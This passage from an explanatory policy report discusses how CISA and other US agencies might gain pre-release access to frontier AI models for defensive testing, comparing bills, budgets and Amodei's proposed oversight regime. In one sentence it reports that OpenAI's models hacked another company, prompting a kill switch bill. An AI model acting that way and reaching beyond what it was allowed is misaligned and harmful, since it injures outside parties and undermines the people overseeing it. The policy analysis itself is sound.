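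This argument is weaker for capability evaluation and detection testing. A tester can't measure an unreleased model without access to it, and a larger red team would still need a model that would carry out an attack. But guaranteed access is useful only when testers are available. If CISA got access for 21 days and had nobody available for the first 18, it would have three days left to test.

The Senate's proposal for fiscal 2027, released on 12 November, would begin to fund both. It recommends about $2.68 billion for CISA, roughly $77 million more than in 2026. It includes over $60 million to fill critical positions, enough for around 340 people at the DHS rate, and at least ten regional offices. MeriTalk reported that it would also set aside at least $5 million for AI-enabled penetration testing, red teaming and automated assessments of civilian agencies. That $5 million is small, but it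 would directly fund detection testing, which none of the access bills clearly provides for CISA. The money still depends on the final appropriations act.

The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, wants Congress to go further. It argues that the cuts destroyed expertise CISA would need for its new duties, and that only Congress can create and fund an independent testing authority. Hiring people and guaranteeing access compete more for lawmakers' attention than for money, since access is comparatively cheap. A law guaranteeing CISA access might make it easier to forget that the agency was short of people.

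### The bills in Congress

These were the main proposals as of early December 2026:

| Bill | Sponsors | Main requirement | Status | Role for CISA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure A.I. Development Act, S.5061 | Warner (Democrat) | Give the NSA the model 21 days before release | In the Senate | Selects one or more Risk Board members and helps set up incident reporting |
| American AI Security Act | Gottheimer (Democrat), Lawler (Republican) | NSA review for 30 days, or 60 with an extension | Introduced 10 November, now with two House committees | None reported |
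| Great American AI Act | Obernolte (Republican), Trahan (Democrat) and others | Audits of large developers, and model access for some open-source developers | Discussion draft, June | Gives grants to open-source developers and works with CAISI |
| FRONTIER Act | Obernolte, Trahan | Independent audits and transparency reports | Introduced in the House | None reported |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Lieu (Democrat), Moran (Republican) | Obey government orders to shut down or slow a dangerous model | Introduced in the House | None reported, though its parent department would give the orders |

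The draft Great American AI Act comes closest to guaranteeing defensive scanning. It would make AI companies give developers of critical open-source software access to advanced models that can find and fix flaws, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Agencies would benefit indirectly, because they run a lot of that software. It would also authorise $100 million a year for CAISI for three years, ten times its present budget, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. The draft immediately ran into trouble over a different provision, which would stop states from passing their own laws on frontier model development.

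In July Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, which turns one part of that draft into a formal bill, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. The AI Kill Switch Act, which followed OpenAI's disclosure that its models had hacked another company, would allow fines of up to $20 million per violation, the newspaper reported in *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled after hack by rogue model*. It would also let Homeland Security turn off a model, but that power would not help CISA analysts get access to one.

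King & Spalding thought in July that Warner's bill was unlikely to pass in its existing form before the end of the session. Any bill that hasn't passed by the time the new Congress begins in January will have to start again. The new Congress may be more receptive. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, counts at least 250 Democrats in the House and 56 in the Senate. If they all voted for an AI bill, it would need only four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes needed to overcome a filibuster.

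A veto would be a much bigger obstacle. President Trump opposes binding AI rules, and overriding him would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, which would require support from up to 40 Republican representatives and 11 Republican senators. Wiblin suggests attaching popular measures to legislation that Congress has to pass anyway. An access right for CISA might fit that approach, since it's narrower than a general system for approving models and easier to describe as helping the government defend itself.

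### Amodei's plan and its critics

On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an outline for legislation that goes well beyond pre-release access. He proposed risk assessments before companies train advanced models or use them internally, and independent tests that would let the government block unsafe models. Outside evaluators would work inside each company with access similar to an employee's. Companies would have to meet safety thresholds before proceeding, and might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to build its successor, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*.

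The reported outline doesn't promise cyber agencies access to a model, but it addresses one weakness of Warner's bill, because an evaluator inside a company could see a dangerous model that the company never plans to release. The proposed wait could also help defenders. If a company has to wait two or three months after finishing a model before building the next one, Congress could let CISA or a shared testing team use the finished model to scan important software during that time. Amodei doesn't appear to have suggested this.

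Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that large companies would shape rules that smaller rivals couldn't afford to follow. He argued that Anthropic could cover the fixed costs because it sells a single family of models, while the many companies building small custom models could not. Lawmakers can answer much of this objection with a size threshold. The Great American AI Act counts a developer as large if its annual revenue exceeds $500 million. Godoy (2026) reported that in May an advocacy group proposed mandatory requirements for companies that spend at least $100 million a year on computing to train frontier models, or earn at least $500 million from AI.

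Sacks's criticism applies more to Warner's bill because the bill defines a frontier model by what it can do, or could do after modification. A start-up that adapted a downloaded model for hacking might have to give it to the NSA. But a size threshold would exempt that start-up even if its model were the most dangerous available. Ya Libnan notes that safety advocates worry about such smaller models, especially ones that people can download and strip of safeguards.

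Other developers support oversight but disagree on its form. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass humans. Companies would have to prove their safeguards before crossing each threshold. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed a global agreement to keep humans in control, and Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft said there was "no path forward without regulation". None of these statements commits a company to giving CISA its next model.

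Mowshowitz supports independent audits of companies' risk reports but worries that a company could game the reports. He also wants Anthropic to explain how the required tests and audits would have any force. Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, has a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to ban AI too powerful for humans to control. Analysts told the Associated Press in September that the leading developers were trying to win public favour and set the terms of their own oversight as they prepared to sell shares (*Anthropic and OpenAI Sound the Alarm on AI Safety*, 2026). That may well be true, and it's a reason for Congress to write the access terms itself, but it doesn't make the developers' warnings about hacking false.

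### Three workable designs

A statutory right of access would be the surest way for CISA to get a model from an unwilling developer. Congress could require developers to give CISA hosted access from a fixed date before release, limit that access to defensive work, and let the agency use it without ONCD's approval. Such a law could have given CISA access to Mythos Preview in March 2026 instead of June.

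The penalty would need to be large. Warner's minimum of $100,000 a day comes to $36.5 million a year, about a third of the usage credits that Anthropic offered its Glasswing partners. The law could set a higher minimum or tie the fine to revenue, as the EU does. A right of access also needs more political support than the other two designs, and it wouldn't apply to a foreign company that publishes its model weights without doing business in the United States.

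*A condition in government contracts* could be easier to adopt. Companies that sell AI to federal agencies would have to give CISA their best defensive models at an agreed price, with rules on use, security and notice before withdrawal. Index.vn's *Americans for Responsible Innovation urges US to vet AI models* describes some existing interest in using contracts this way. The administration could probably put such terms in new contracts without waiting for Congress, and a company could negotiate limits on offensive use.

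Requiring access through contracts would have been unreliable in April, because Anthropic was still in court with the administration and had little reason to count on federal business. Contract conditions don't bind a developer that has no contract. If a company refuses, the government's usual penalty is to stop buying its products, which deprives defenders of the model they wanted. Contracts therefore suit companies that want to work with the government and have a stable relationship with it.

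*A funded shared testing centre* would require the least from CISA. Permanent staff would maintain the models, the simulated networks and the containment, and agencies would bring copies of their code or systems. CISA could send a few specialists instead of building everything itself. Warner's test-bed would also let infrastructure companies and the firms that maintain their systems find out how a new model affects those systems before its release. A shared centre concentrates the risk of theft, but it's easier to secure than a copy of the weights at every agency.

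The centre would still need developers to supply models, either voluntarily or under legal compulsion. It also couldn't replace tests on live networks. Payment could be another obstacle. Warner's bill would charge other federal agencies enough to recover the NSA's costs. Had it been in force during the shutdown in the spring of 2026, CISA might have had a right to use the test-bed but no lawful way to pay for it.

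The bill also directs the NSA to draw on resources from a 2023 executive order that Trump has since revoked, so a test-bed would probably need new money. Congress could combine the designs by keeping the duty Warner would place on developers, paying for the centre directly, and giving CISA a set number of free testing days for each new model.
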